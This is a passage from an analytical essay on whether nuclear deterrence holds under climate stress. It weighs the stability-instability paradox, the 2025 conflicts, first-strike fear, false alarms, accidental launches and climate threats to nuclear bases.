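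Krepon sees a different pattern in these wars: both pairs of neighbours fought soon after showing that they had nuclear weapons, when they knew little about each other's arsenals and had poor lines of communication. If he is right, the wars of 1969 and 1999 are better guides to new nuclear rivalries than to old ones, such as China and India's. But India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, 27 years after their 1998 tests, which suggests that the danger does not simply fade with time.

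### The statistical tests

Kroenig and Trager also tested their model on 624 yearly observations of pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a military dispute in 10 per cent of years, compared with 4 per cent for unstable pairs. After allowing for distance, trade and other factors, they estimated that stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952 per cent.

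That is a rise from only about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year, and both estimates are very uncertain. The second could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.4 per cent. The definition of stability is also crude, since weapons that can reach an enemy may not survive its first strike. The result held without the United States and the Soviet Union. It counts against Powell's model, because most disputes are small and his model predicts fewer small fights when the balance is stable. The two border wars, however, point in the model's favour.

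Bailo and Goldsmith's synthetic-control study compared India and Pakistan with a weighted mix of other rival pairs. The mix was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel and 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, with Nicaragua and Costa Rica making up most of the rest. Conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply after 1990, when both had a nuclear capability, but hardly changed in the comparison mix.

Of the three cases, only India and Pakistan fit the paradox. Conflict between China and India after 1988 stayed close to the level of its artificial counterpart, which was near zero. Conflict between North Korea and the United States after 2006 was lower than predicted, though only four years of data were available. Even the India-Pakistan result is weaker support than it appears, because theorists developed the paradox partly with that rivalry in mind, and an insurgency in Kashmir that began shortly before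 1990 could explain much of the increase in conflict.

Their index also gives every war with 1,000 or more deaths the top score for deaths, so Kargil gets the same death score as the 1971 war that broke up Pakistan. The wars could have become smaller even as conflict became more frequent. Sood (2026) lists three wars between 1947 and 1971, then Kargil and five military crises since the 1998 tests, and credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war. But India and Pakistan also fought no war between 1971 and 1998, and for much of that time Pakistan had no bomb.

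Drawing on Powell, Bailo and Goldsmith predicted that the paradox would appear where the weaker state cares more about the dispute. They judged that neither China nor India had cared greatly about their border since the 1960s. By melting glaciers, climate change could make the border matter much more to India, which has about half of China's military and economic capabilities. The pair would then move toward the conditions in which Powell expects small attacks. This is a reason for concern but not a forecast, because North Korea and the United States already met those conditions and fought no more than expected. The data end in 2010, before the border confrontations of 2017 and 2020.

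### The wars of 2025

Park (2026) argues in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* that nuclear weapons have lowered the threshold for conventional war. He examines the 2025 conflicts between Israel and Iran, India and Pakistan, and Russia and Ukraine. He thinks governments in each conflict trusted nuclear weapons to limit escalation and so used conventional force more freely.

Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons, so Snyder's mechanism, in which two nuclear-armed states feel safe from each other's arsenals, does not apply directly to those wars. Park replies that the limit on escalation comes from their patrons. Russia would not fight the United States over Iran, and NATO would not fight Russia over Ukraine, which left Israel and Russia free to attack.

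Park's explanation of the timing is harder to defend. The same nine states had nuclear weapons in 2023 and in 2025, so possessing them cannot by itself explain why conflicts between states became more common in those two years. Thailand and Cambodia also clashed in 2025, though neither has nuclear weapons. Park looks only at conflicts that happened, so he cannot tell how often nuclear-armed states had a dispute and did not fight. He also treats both the attacks and the outside mediation that ended the fighting between India and Pakistan as effects of nuclear weapons, which makes his theory hard to refute. He mentions that precise weapons may be another cause, because they let leaders believe they can choose exactly how much damage to do.

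The evidence better supports a narrower version of his argument. Russia's nuclear arsenal has helped keep NATO troops out of Ukraine and prevent a no-fly zone there. The United States, Britain and France have sent weapons and intelligence instead. The war has gone on since 2022 without becoming a war between Russia and NATO, which is better evidence that deterrence works between great powers than that the threshold for war has fallen in general.

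### Dams, fishing grounds and strips of border

Fear of nuclear war can also deter the defender from counterattacking. Suppose an army seizes a strip of border worth 10 to the country that loses it. A counterattack would have an 80 per cent chance of success and bring losses of 3, so its expected gain is 5. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 10,000, a one-in-2,000 chance of it cancels that gain. If the army had instead seized a province worth 1,000, and recovering it meant losses of 100, the defender would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 7 per cent. An attacker who understands this will seize the strip rather than the province.

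Schram's model produces the same result. When neither side values something much, more nuclear risk can make seizures more common, because the defender becomes unwilling to fight for it. The attacker can also divide what it wants into pieces, none of them worth a war. Ten pieces together may be worth fighting for, but the defender has to decide about them one at a time. The defender can respond by placing one of Schelling's trip wires on the next piece.

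States could seize some prizes in climate disputes more easily than others. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent only if it has a limited conventional option, meaning an operation that can succeed without escalating further than the state wants. A state often has such an option along a high mountain border, where a few hundred soldiers may be able to hold a ridge. Dams are less promising targets because they may lie far behind the border, and a downstream country that bombs a full reservoir floods its own farms. A dam under construction is more tempting because its reservoir is not yet full. Seizing one dam also doesn't secure the river, since the upstream country can build another above it.

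Fishing grounds are probably the easiest to contest, because nobody lives there and no army has to cross a border. A coast guard can push a rival's boats out a little at a time. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) conclude in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* that China and the United States are more likely to fight a limited war in East Asian waters than the Cold War blocs were to fight one on land in Europe, and that such a war might turn into a limited nuclear one. But Taiwan matters much more than fish, and quarrels over fish would more likely bring rammings and warning shots. The main danger is that these would happen near forces preparing for a war over Taiwan.

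Deterrence therefore protects small, divisible prizes least. They are also the easiest to share, which gives governments a less damaging option than a raid.

To turn a clash over a ridge into a great-power war, both governments would have to commit their main forces for a sustained period and lose many times what the ridge is worth. That would be a bad choice even without nuclear weapons, and the risk of nuclear war makes it much worse. The ridge's low value makes it tempting to seize, but it also gives both sides a reason to stop. A climate-driven clash on the border between China and India is much more likely than a climate-driven war between them. A clash could still grow if pride or public anger raised the stakes. The stakes also rose during the Sino-Soviet clashes on the Ussuri.

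### Allies and proxies

A government that is afraid to fight a nuclear-armed rival directly can support a proxy force instead. Krepon describes how the United States and the Soviet Union channelled their rivalry into proxy wars, and Atwell and Logan's statistics suggest that nuclear-armed pairs fight indirectly more often. Pakistan increased its support for militants in Kashmir as it acquired a covert nuclear capability. Even Hagerty did not think nuclear weapons deterred guerrilla warfare. In the river dispute, the downstream government might arm militants to sabotage the dam and deny its involvement, and a drought would make recruits easier to find.

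Fighting through proxies lowers the risk of war between the great powers by keeping their armies apart, but it harms the people in the countries where they compete. Park thinks the limit on escalation has made the war in Ukraine longer, because neither side can force an end to it. Patrons may also fail to control the groups they support, and the country attacked may hold the patron responsible. India's strikes on Pakistan in 2025 followed attacks by insurgents. A militant attack on a dam could cause the direct clash the patron had hoped to avoid.

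A great power is more committed to an ally than to a proxy because it has publicly promised to defend the ally. If China and the Philippines fought over a reef and its fish, the United States would have to decide whether to keep its promise over something it hardly values for itself. In Schram's model, nuclear risk makes a defender in that position less willing to fight, and only more conventional forces can offset this. American warships near the reef would probably do more to deter a seizure than American nuclear weapons would.

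## Panic, misreading and accident

The fourth premise of the case for deterrence is that war does not start through panic, misreading or accident. This premise could fail in four ways. A government might strike first because it expects an attack. Conventional fighting might damage a country's nuclear forces and frighten its leaders into using what they have left. A warning system might show an attack that isn't happening. Or someone might launch a weapon by mistake or without permission.

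### Striking first out of fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could still reason their way into a war. In *The strategy of conflict*, he compared them to an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

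Some invented numbers show when fear is enough. Suppose being struck first costs a country 100 and striking first costs it 50. Striking first is cheaper because it destroys part of the enemy's arsenal and so weakens the reply. If nobody strikes, nobody loses anything. Let q be the government's estimate of the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting has an expected cost of 100q, so the government strikes if

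100q > 50,

which means if q is above 50 per cent. Call this level its trigger. If a first strike would destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons and cost the striker only 20, the trigger falls to 20 per cent. If the enemy has a secure second-strike force and striking costs 95, the trigger rises to 95 per cent. Leaders are hardly ever 95 per cent sure of an attack, so a crisis between two countries with secure forces is close to stable. Full crisis stability, where neither side gains by striking first even when it thinks war is near, would need a cost of 100.

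Schelling therefore cared little whether two arsenals were equal. In the Old West, a revolver let either man kill the other but didn't ensure that both would die, so the man who drew first had the advantage and could say afterwards, "He was about to kill me in self-defense." If both men could count on living long enough to shoot back, neither would have much reason to draw.

He also tested the idea that fear feeds on itself, with each side's worry adding a little to the other's. In his model the danger jumps rather than building up gradually. Suppose each of two river states believes there is a 15 per cent chance that the other will strike through madness or error. The upstream state will strike first if it thinks the chance of attack is above 50 per cent, and the downstream state if it thinks the chance is above 20. Both wait, and the only risk comes from madness or error. If the 15 per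 cent rises to 30, the upstream state would still wait on that figure alone, but the downstream state would strike. Upstream leaders can work this out, so they expect an attack for certain and strike as well.

The downstream country's threshold for striking was low because the upstream arsenal was easy to destroy. An exposed arsenal therefore endangers its owner, both by tempting the neighbour to strike and by giving the owner reason to fear that it will. It also endangers the neighbour, who would be safer if the upstream missiles were better hidden. Schelling compared the two countries to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

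The model simplifies panic by assuming that both governments know the chance of error exactly, whereas real leaders would be guessing at it with little sleep. They might also refuse to start a nuclear war at any odds, since waiting leaves some chance that no war happens. No government has ever launched a nuclear first strike out of fear, but Israel, expecting war, launched a conventional one in June 1967 and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. In a crisis on the Himalayan border, Indian or Chinese commanders might see a similar advantage in hitting airfields and missile batteries first, and the loss from doing so would be far below 50. By this reasoning, fear could cause a conventional great-power war much more easily than a nuclear one, unless the risk of escalation made the conventional strike look nearly as dangerous to the attacker.

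The 95 per cent trigger holds only while nuclear weapons can hide, and strategists have argued for years over whether better sensors and AI will find them. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the worry that pattern recognition across satellite images, acoustic sensors and intercepted signals will expose forces that once went undetected. Chinese military researchers share this worry. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, relays a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, including a warning that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Asia Times carries a forecast that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies, and Brookes (2026) told a US commission that China is linking sensors in the air, on the surface and on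 the seabed to hunt submarines. Most of the technical work on submarines is more reassuring. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that only one of the technologies under discussion, AI processing of passive sonar, would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects new technology to protect these submarines more than it threatens them. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now, though warming will change how sound travels through the water (*Climate Change and Military Power*, 2024). These findings don't cover missiles on land, where China has built about 320 silos that satellites can photograph. Chinese leaders who believed their missiles were exposed would have a reason to fire early in a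 crisis, even if they were wrong.

### When conventional attacks hit nuclear forces

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional campaign could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. He studied how NATO's plans for a war in Europe would have affected Soviet nuclear forces. The US Navy intended to hunt Soviet submarines in their home waters off northern Norway, where many Soviet missile submarines also operated. If missile submarines were lost, Soviet leaders could not have known whether the Americans wanted to protect American shipping or to disarm the Soviet Union. Russia still bases missile submarines there, so a clash between Russia and Norway over Arctic resources would take place near part of Russia's second-strike force.

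Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, applied the argument to a war between China and the United States. Chinese leaders might conclude that American conventional attacks were meant to disarm them, or to prepare for a nuclear strike that would, and might see limited nuclear use as their "least-bad response". Talmadge writes that attacks on missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems would alarm them most. In *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, an essay published by Majalla, Talmadge gives submarines as an example. China could use conventionally armed submarines to blockade Taiwan's harbours, and American forces hunting them might sink one that carried nuclear missiles. On land, China mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces, so American pilots might hit nuclear missiles by mistake, according to Defense Priorities' *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear* (2024). Defense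 Priorities adds that Chinese leaders who were losing might become more willing to use nuclear weapons, even if they had never planned to.

An attacker can cause the same alarm without attacking any missiles. Acton (2018) points out that many radars and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them during a conventional war to protect its satellites. Officers in Moscow could mistake the loss of those radars for the first step of a nuclear attack. Acton thinks cyber operations may be especially risky, because a country that discovers an intruder in its command network can't easily tell what the intruder intends.

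India came close to testing this in its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes how quickly the conflict escalated to airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. One target was Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India had conventional military reasons to hit the base, and the fighting stopped later the same day.

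Other scholars think the danger is small. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* examines three ways a major conventional war between the two countries might turn nuclear. China might fire its nuclear weapons before it lost them, someone might launch one without authority or by accident, or one side might strike to limit the damage it expected to suffer. The article calls the overall risk "extremely low". Ukraine's experience gives this view some support. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable Russian bombers in 2025, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to think a disarming nuclear strike would follow, as they might have if American missiles had hit the same targets.

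Chinese strategists tend to share the optimistic view, and *Dangerous Confidence?* treats their confidence as a hazard. It attributes this confidence partly to China's long practice of planning nuclear and conventional strategy separately, and partly to the other means of pressure China has acquired in space, cyberspace and conventional missiles. American experts worry more about inadvertent escalation but are more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. In 2026 Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, spoke of developing "rationally employable, limited options" for a war between great powers, as Perry World House reports. Leaders in Beijing might therefore fail to notice that they were close to a nuclear war, while leaders in Washington might think they could start a small one and stop. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, likewise finds that widening gaps in perception,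 more than deliberate design, now shape the two countries' nuclear relationship.

A war that began over a glacier would give commanders less reason to attack command centres and submarines than a war over Taiwan would, so Talmadge's mechanism would become likely only once the fighting had spread well beyond the disputed ground.

### Longer wars

In *Nuclear Risks Rise as Great-Power Conflict Goes On*, Biggs (2024) argues that the chance of nuclear use grows the longer a great-power war lasts. Biggs, a research psychologist with the US Navy, thinks fear of retaliation and the nuclear taboo are strongest at the start, when the deaths are only projected. After years of fighting, people have seen or done things that violate their moral beliefs, and many ease the tension by changing those beliefs. Revenge also becomes a motive, and a government facing total defeat may stop fearing retaliation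 because it expects to be destroyed anyway.

He also argues that two countries in the same war may be at different stages of it. If the United States joined the war in Ukraine directly, American leaders would be making early-war decisions against Russian leaders who had been fighting for years. The same could happen if China entered a long war between India and Pakistan.

Biggs relies on two weak cases. The United States used the bomb at the end of a brutal war with Japan, but it had no bomb until July 1945, and Japan could not retaliate. The Cold War never became a direct war, so it contains no late-war decisions to compare with early ones. Russia has fought in Ukraine for four years without using nuclear weapons, which is slight evidence against a steep rise in the risk of nuclear use as a war goes on. However, Biggs expects the danger to come when a government is near collapse, and Russia's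 is not.

Long wars are also more dangerous in Schram's model, even if nobody's morals change. Using more force to finish sooner makes sense in that model, but it could be a mistake in a war between great powers, because a quick and overwhelming campaign is the kind most likely to hit the other side's radars, submarines and command posts.

### False alarms

A warning system can miss a real attack or show one that isn't there, and adjusting it to make one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If a leader thought that morning that the chance of an attack was p, then after an alarm the chance that the attack is real is

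0.99p ÷ (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)).

The table combines this with the triggers from Schelling's game.

| Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real | Triggers at which the government strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | None |
| 1 in 2,000 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 in 500 | 66% | 20% and 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 20% and 50% |

A false alarm that would be harmless in a quiet year could start a war in a bad week. A drought that led to border fighting would move leaders down the table, even though the warning equipment would be as reliable as before. Leaders with secure forces are protected even in the last row, because they can wait to see whether anything lands. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling asked for forces "that do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

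The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system showed the launch of one American missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had picked up nothing. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no power to launch anything himself, so several other people would also have had to make mistakes before the Soviet Union launched its missiles.

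During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion, and the operators traced the error.

A more recent mistake directly involved two great powers. The US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026, according to a CNN report relayed in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An intelligence report had wrongly described the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons because an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the material. Officials found the error and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in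 *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accepts that judgement. It seems too strong, because China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of war. AI may also help to catch such errors. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information.

Schelling found that warning systems also affect each other. A government that fears an attack makes its own system more sensitive, which raises the chance that a false alarm will lead it to strike. Its rival sees that risk and makes its own system more sensitive too. Both would be safer if they agreed to be less quick to react, but neither could check that the other had kept the agreement, because safety depends most on how long a leader will wait to be sure, which no inspector can measure. A third country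 or group could also exploit the mutual suspicion. Schelling cites work by Arthur Lee Burns on wars that an outsider deliberately provokes between two others with an attack that nobody can trace.

### Launches nobody ordered

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers enforcing the blockade of Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew had lost contact with Moscow, the batteries were low and the heat was extreme. According to a crew member's later account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission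 from Moscow, killing its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured retaliating at once if a plane was shot down, but he decided against it.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile and its government protested, but Pakistan did not fire back. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An inquiry then found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the Indian government dismissed three of them.

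China and India have traditionally kept most of their nuclear warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which makes an accidental launch very unlikely. Missiles on submarines on patrol must already have their warheads fitted, and governments may fit other warheads during a crisis, so the protection is weakest when leaders are most afraid. A government that wants its weapons to survive a surprise attack has to let more people control them in more places, which creates more chances for a mistake.

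### Did the safeguards work?

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of American nuclear forces for near-accidents. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a fault. On this view, extra safety devices can themselves cause accidents, and officers who fear blame hide errors that others could learn from. In one of Sagan's examples, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was wired wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, where it sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

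Waltz, who debated Sagan for years, replied that nuclear weapons make the people who handle them careful, and that none of these errors led to a nuclear explosion. Defenders of this view can argue that the safeguards worked each time. The reply is serious because most of the incidents were several steps away from a launch, and governments learned from some of them. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

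How reassuring the record is depends on how many incidents there were. In *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global* (2021), Rohlfing, then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, counts dozens of accidents with nuclear forces and says the world has been "extremely lucky". She put the chance of a global nuclear catastrophe at about half a per cent a year. Suppose there were 30 dangerous incidents, each with the same chance of ending in disaster. If that chance was 10 per cent, the odds of surviving all 30 were about 4 per cent, so the record makes such a high figure unlikely. The odds were 21 per cent if the chance was 5 per cent, and 74 per cent if it was 1 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the safeguards fail one time in a hundred or one time in twenty.

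Both safeguards and luck kept these incidents from escalating. The ground radars that helped Petrov were a designed safeguard, but nobody had put Arkhipov on B-59 to restrain its captain, and India's missile could have hit a crowded town. In several cases, the people involved doubted that they were under attack because a surprise attack made no sense to them. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. That is the logic of deterrence, so deterrence deserves some of the credit for the safeguards.

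That scepticism would be harder to keep up during a war. None of these errors happened while two nuclear-armed states were exchanging fire on each other's territory. Pakistani officers could assume in March 2022 that a single unexplained missile was a mistake, but in May 2025 the same missile would have arrived among many that India had fired on purpose.

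## How climate stress could weaken or strengthen deterrence

The fifth premise of the case for deterrence is that the other four stay true as long as the climate keeps changing. In the worked example, a government decides against seizing a disputed resource once it sees more than a 0.5 per cent chance that the war will turn nuclear. That figure assumes that the resource is worth 100 and that the government loses nothing by staying at peace, and climate change could make both assumptions wrong.

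If the resource is a river and shortages make it worth 1,000, the expected gain from attacking rises to

0.7 × 1,000 − 20 = 680,

and the government will accept a chance of nuclear escalation of up to 680 ÷ 10,000, or 6.8 per cent. Or the river may still be worth 100, but keeping the peace may cost the country 200 in lost harvests that an attack would prevent. Attacking is then better than waiting if

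50 − 10,000q > −200,

which means if q, the chance of escalation, is below 2.5 per cent. The results change a good deal with small changes to the story.

| Situation | Attack stops paying above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5% |
| River worth 1,000 | 6.8% |
| River worth 1,000, and the conventional war costs 500 | 2% |
| Peace costs 200, and any attack ends the loss | 2.5% |
| Peace costs 200, and only a victory ends the loss | 1.9% |
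| Peace costs 200, and no attack ends the loss | 0.5% |

In the last row, the country loses 200 whether or not it fights, so the loss doesn't affect the comparison. A climate loss weakens deterrence only if leaders think a war would recover it.

### Losses that a war could recover

If 10,000 stands for nearly everything a country has, 1,000 is a tenth of that and 200 a fiftieth, and climate change could cause national losses that large. In *A New Argument for Nuclear Arms Control*, Brill (2023) cites an estimate by the insurer Swiss Re that warming of 1.5°C could leave China's economy 6.6 per cent smaller by mid-century than it would otherwise have been, and that warming of 2.6°C could leave it 18 per cent smaller. He also cites a study estimating an American loss of up to 10 per cent by 2100. Comparing lost income with the harm from a nuclear war is crude, but it suggests that 200 and 1,000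 are not absurd figures for a badly affected country.

Most of those losses come from heat, storms and rising seas, which a war could not reverse. A war could recover only losses that come from things a neighbour controls, such as a river's flow, a fishing ground or a strip of farmland. These are a small part of the total for China or the United States, but a much larger part for Pakistan, which waters its crops from rivers that reach it through India. Even there, capturing a dam would secure only a share of a shrinking river, and the fighting might wreck the canals.

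Higher stakes also tend to raise the risk. A river that has become worth 1,000 to one country is probably worth about as much to the other, which will then fight harder and accept more danger. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) cites two guesses at how high the danger can get. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in three. In 2022 American agencies put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Nobody can check such numbers, but both are far above 6.8 per cent. A government that expected that much danger would leave the river alone even at ten times its old value. The government most likely to attack is one that expects little danger, either because the prize seems to matter little to its owner or because its leaders are deceiving themselves.

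### Leaders who expect to lose

People do not treat a loss of 200 and a missed gain of 200 as equal, although the calculation does. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge outcomes against a reference point, usually what they already have, and that losses weigh about twice as heavily as equal gains. People who face a sure loss will often take a gamble to escape it, even on bad odds. This main finding of prospect theory is the best-tested reason to think that a country losing its water might run risks that a country seeking more water would refuse.

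In 2020 the political scientists Berejikian and Zwald tested prospect theory on crises in which one state protects another. They offered members of the public, recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks, a choice of military options and varied only the wording of the possible results. The wording changed how much risk people accepted and how willing they were to escalate, which is evidence that attitudes to risk in a crisis are not fixed. But the participants faced no real threat of attack, and the researchers chose the reference point for them. Prospect theory does not predict which reference point a prime minister would choose.

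Prospect theory also finds that people exaggerate small chances, which writers on desperate states seldom mention. Suppose a drought will certainly cause a country a loss of 200 units, and a war would prevent this but bring a chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 10,000. A government that simply compared average losses would accept a chance of up to 2 per cent. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates, a loss fifty times larger feels only about thirty-one times as bad, which raises the acceptable chance to 3.2 per cent. But their subjects also treated a risk of 0.7 per cent roughly as if it were 3.2 per cent. With both effects, the government would accept a chance of only about 0.7 per cent, so it would be more cautious than one that compared averages. People who gamble to escape a sure loss also buy insurance against rare disasters, and nuclear war over a river is closer to the second case.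 This caution disappears when the chance is so small that people treat it as zero, which could easily happen with a raid.

The speed of the loss matters too. People get used to what they have, so farmers whose land dries out over forty years may stop comparing it with what it was at the start. If a neighbouring country fills a reservoir in one dry season, people downstream have no time to adjust. Shared losses can also make bargaining harder. If a glacier that supplies both countries is shrinking, each will see any water it gives up as a further loss, and neither will feel it is gaining anything.

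### States that expect to decline

A state may also fight because it expects to be weaker later, as Fearon's declining power does. In *Preventive War*, Levy defines this kind of war as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in the balance of power between two states. It differs from the panicky first strikes that Schelling modelled because the attacker fears being in a worse position in ten or twenty years, not being attacked tomorrow. Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the motive should be stronger the faster a state expects to decline, the weaker it expects to end up, and the more likely it thinks a later war is.

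The closest precedent is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. In the same journal issue as Levy, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Japan's leaders attacked because they expected decline. Other countries' trade restrictions were about to cut them off from resources they badly needed, and war seemed the lesser evil. A government that saw its farmland failing and its food suppliers halting exports might reason the same way. But Japan's leaders could hope to replace the lost oil by capturing oilfields within reach, and none of their enemies had nuclear weapons.

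Clive Hamilton, an Australian writer on climate politics, thinks historians of great-power war have overlooked the danger from climate change. In *The Rise of Resilience Power, and Odd Arne Westad’s Climate Disavowal*, he complains that the Yale historian's recent book, *The Coming Storm*, compares today's powers with those of 1914 without even a footnote on climate change. Hamilton argues that warming will weaken the great powers at different rates, and that China is by far the most exposed. Some 400 million people live on the North China Plain, where heat and humidity are close to levels that make outdoor work impossible. China also imports much of its food from regions that are under threat themselves. Hamilton expects the most dangerous power to be "the most desperate" one, and because China's ruling party stakes its legitimacy on growth and order, he fears that a stressed China could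 be more volatile than Germany was before 1914.

The complaint about the omission is fair, because a book on the prospects for world war should at least say why climate change will not matter. But Hamilton's forecast about China is conjecture, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

- The decline would be slow. Swiss Re's worst figure for China in Brill's account, 18 per cent, works out at about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year if it builds up steadily from 2021 to 2048. China's growth has often changed by more than that from one year to the next.
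- Only decline relative to a rival gives a reason for preventive war. India is also badly exposed, in some respects more than China by Hamilton's own account, so warming may do little to the balance between them.
- Hamilton reports that China is spending heavily on water transfers, flood-absorbing cities and thousands of kilometres of seawall while the United States lags behind. A state that is adapting faster than its rival has less reason to expect to fall behind.
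- States that expect to fall behind seldom attack. An article on Bismarck in Military Strategy Magazine notes that in most historical cases they bought weapons, conscripted soldiers or otherwise built up their strength.

Nuclear weapons further weaken the motive for preventive war. Such a war makes sense if it can stop a rival from dominating later, but no war can do that while the rival keeps a second-strike force. The declining state also has less to fear, because its warheads do not lose their power when its economy shrinks. North Korea, for example, is poor but still deters invasion. Since deterrence protects small targets least, a nuclear power that did act early would be more likely to seize something small than to start a large war.

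### Disorder and control of the weapons

A government that can no longer keep public order might also lose control of its nuclear weapons. Klare describes a scenario in which drought and failed monsoons bring chaos to Pakistan, and radical Islamists seize nuclear weapons with help from parts of the army. American special forces have rehearsed finding and securing those weapons, but such a raid would be an act of war. Klare also suggests that India, Pakistan and China may each break apart as water runs short.

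There is little evidence so far that climate stress loosens a state's control of its nuclear weapons. Floods in 2022 affected some 33 million people in Pakistan, a few months after parliament had removed the prime minister, but there were no reports that the army lost any control of the arsenal. The Soviet Union's breakup in 1991 was a harder test, because thousands of warheads were spread across several republics. Russia had brought them all back to its own territory by 1996, and nobody is known to have stolen one. But those governments had American money and cooperation, and nobody was at war with them, so the breakup of another nuclear-armed state might go worse. It is also unclear how the theft of a Pakistani weapon would lead to a war between great powers, unless the United States raided Pakistan and China intervened.

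Disorder in a nuclear state may make outsiders more careful. States that scored higher on Sanaei's index of the risk of unauthorized nuclear use became targets of fewer disputes. A rival might prefer to leave an unstable nuclear state alone, though that state's own citizens are most likely to suffer from its instability.

### Floods, fires and bases

There is better evidence for climate change's physical effects on nuclear forces than for any of its political effects, because some of the physical effects have already happened. On 27 February 2024 a grass fire in Texas moved towards the Pantex plant, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. The fire came within four miles of the site boundary, according to the government's resident safety inspectors (Holloway and Stott, *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 1, 2024*, 2024). The plant declared an emergency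 and sent most of its staff away. It was working normally again the next day (McKenzie and Diaz-Maurin, *Texas wildfires force major nuclear weapons facility to briefly pause operations*, 2024).

*How Climate Change Challenges the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (Kwong, 2023) examines one base for each part of the American nuclear force, which consists of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers.

Kings Bay in Georgia is one of only two American ports that can fully support missile submarines, and the sea there could rise by around a metre by 2100. The missiles, which weigh about 59 tonnes each, travel from the assembly buildings to the loading wharves on a single main road with two bridges. Flooding could close the road, and a severe hurricane could fill the channel with silt. Submarines can change crews at sea, but they have to surface to do it, which makes them easier to find. They would also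 miss the roughly 35 days of servicing that normally follow a patrol. Britain also collects its submarine missiles from Kings Bay, and it has no other nuclear weapons.

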